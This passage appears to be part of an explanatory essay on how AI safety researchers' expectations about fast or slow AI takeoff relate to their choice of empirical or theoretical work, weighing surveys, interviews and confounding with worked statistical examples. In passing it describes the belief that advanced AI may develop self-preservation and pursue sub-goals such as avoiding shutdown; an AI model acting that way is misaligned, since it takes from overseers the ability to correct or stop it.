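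The interviews had little chance of revealing a link between fast takeoff and theory, because hardly any theorists took part. McLean approached some MIRI staff, but none were available. Nine of the 17 experts criticised the field's reliance on theoretical arguments about AI risk, and four criticised its research on similar grounds. A commenter on *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the sample over-represented technical researchers and people close to Open Philanthropy or the AGI companies, and expected technical researchers to be more likely than others to prefer empirical work to conceptual work. Another reader replied that "representative" could mean several things, such as counting everyone in the field equally or giving more weight to influential people.

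### Familiarity with safety arguments

Researchers may also share expectations and research preferences because they have read the same things. For example, someone who learned about AI risk from MIRI's writing would have read arguments for both fast takeoff and agent foundations.

Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some idea of how closely familiarity with safety arguments is related to beliefs and priorities. Of its 111 respondents, 66.3% described themselves as academic researchers, 16.3% as working in industry and 9.3% as safety researchers. Those percentages are consistent with only 86 people having answered the question, which would mean only eight were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

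Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that AI would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off if it misbehaved, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. They were less familiar with safety research and wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. They were more familiar with safety research and gave it higher priority.

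The terms Field asked about included instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Familiarity with it had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval is −0.40 to −0.05. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity is therefore modestly related to both beliefs and priorities.

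The survey included no question about takeoff. Its question about AGI timelines was about when people *should* build AGI, so the answers were preferences rather than forecasts. The closest it came to a forecast was the statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a judgment about timing with one about priority. A researcher who expects AGI in 2060 might still disagree with the statement, because preparation could take decades.

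If familiarity were the only link between takeoff expectations and agendas, the correlation between them would equal familiarity's correlation with one multiplied by its correlation with the other. If both were 0.23, the result would be about 0.05, far too small for any of these surveys to detect. A result of 0.3 would require both to be about 0.55. They could be that high, since self-rated knowledge of a few terms is a crude measure of what someone has read, but nothing in the survey suggests that they are.

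The correlation of −0.23 may itself come largely from the few safety researchers. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.57 for the statement that risks are overstated, while academics and industry researchers together averaged about 3.3. That gap is about 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence. With safety researchers making up 9% of the sample, the difference between the groups would produce a correlation of

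−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ −0.18.

Most of the reported relationship could then exist without familiarity making any difference among academics or among industry researchers.

Field also tested whether safety arguments change people's minds by randomly assigning respondents one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI, used as a baseline. Opinions moved slightly towards more concern, but the data weren't enough to establish that the readings caused this. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, and comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.84 standard deviations or more. The experiment is also a poor guide to the effect of years spent in the field. People who were already worried may have sought out the safety literature, so their concern could explain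 their familiarity with it.

### When the employer explains both answers

The same problem could affect a survey that asked about takeoff and agendas directly. In an invented example, Company A and Institute B each employ 50 alignment researchers. Company A mainly does empirical work, and most of its researchers expect a fast takeoff. Institute B mainly does theory, and most of its researchers expect a slow one.

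| Employer | Expected takeoff | Researchers | Doing empirical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Fast | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Company A | Slow | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Institute B | Fast | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Institute B | Slow | 40 | 8 (20%) |

At each of the two employers, takeoff expectations make no difference to what people work on. But across both employers combined, 34 of the 50 people who expect a fast takeoff do empirical work (68%), compared with 16 of the 50 who expect a slow one (32%). The correlation is 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52.

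Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both answers and makes them appear related. For example, if working at Company A has a correlation of 0.6 with expecting a fast takeoff and 0.6 with doing empirical work, and nothing else links the two, they will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with each other. Unlike self-selection into a survey, confounding can happen even if everyone responds.

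Confounding can also hide the relationship that the argument for theory predicts. Suppose the numbers of people with each expectation stay the same, but 60% of those who expect a fast takeoff and 90% of those who expect a slow one do empirical work in Company A, compared with 10% and 40% in Institute B. Within each organisation, people who expect a fast takeoff are then 30 percentage points more likely to do theory. But when the two organisations are combined, half of the people with each expectation do empirical work, so the correlation is zero.

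In Field and colleagues' interviews, people at frontier companies seemed to have different expectations from people elsewhere, which makes the first part of this example plausible. Frontier companies also have reasons to favour experiments, because they own the newest models and the computers to run them. A researcher's country could have a similar effect. A professor in China told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and that people there doubt an intelligence explosion is possible.

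As with differences in wording, an analyst can remove the influence of employers by calculating the correlation within each organisation and then averaging the results. This requires more than a few respondents per employer, which most surveys of staff at AI safety organisations didn't get.

The correction can also remove a real effect of expectations on work. Suppose the 40 people at Company A who expect a fast takeoff joined because they expected one and wanted to run experiments on the newest models. Their expectations would have influenced their work through their choice of employer, but a comparison within each organisation would still show a correlation of zero. The interviewees who said that believers in a fast takeoff choose to join frontier companies described the first step of this process, but did not say whether joining leads people to a particular alignment agenda.

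### When the work comes first

Researchers' work could also shape their expectations. Suppose 50 alignment researchers do empirical work and 50 do theory, and half of each group expects a fast takeoff. Over the next two years, 15 of the 25 empirical researchers who expected a slow takeoff come to expect a fast one after watching the models they test improve. No theorist changes their mind, and nobody changes agenda.

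A survey at the end would find that 62% of those who expect a fast takeoff do empirical work, compared with 29% of those who expect a slow one, a correlation of 0.31. All of them had chosen their work before their expectations diverged, but the result would look as though expecting a fast takeoff had led people to do empirical work.

Theorists' work could also affect their expectations, through the kind of motivated reasoning that Charbel-Raphaël suspected. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a broader version of this charge when she told McLean that people in AI safety had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was to do work they found fun and interesting. Among theorists, this bias would produce the correlation between expecting fast takeoff and doing theory that the original argument predicts, but with the causation reversed.

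In other cases, a researcher's beliefs about takeoff and choice of work have a common source. Ole Jorgensen, who later joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute, suspected that many people in the field defer to others without realising it. A new researcher might adopt both a view of takeoff and a research agenda from a supervisor, then sincerely tell an interviewer that one led to the other.

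Better models could also change researchers' agendas and their takeoff expectations at the same time. Hubinger says better models made experiments more useful, and they may have convinced some of the same people that takeoff would be fast. The field would then move towards empirical work and expect faster takeoffs without either change causing the other.
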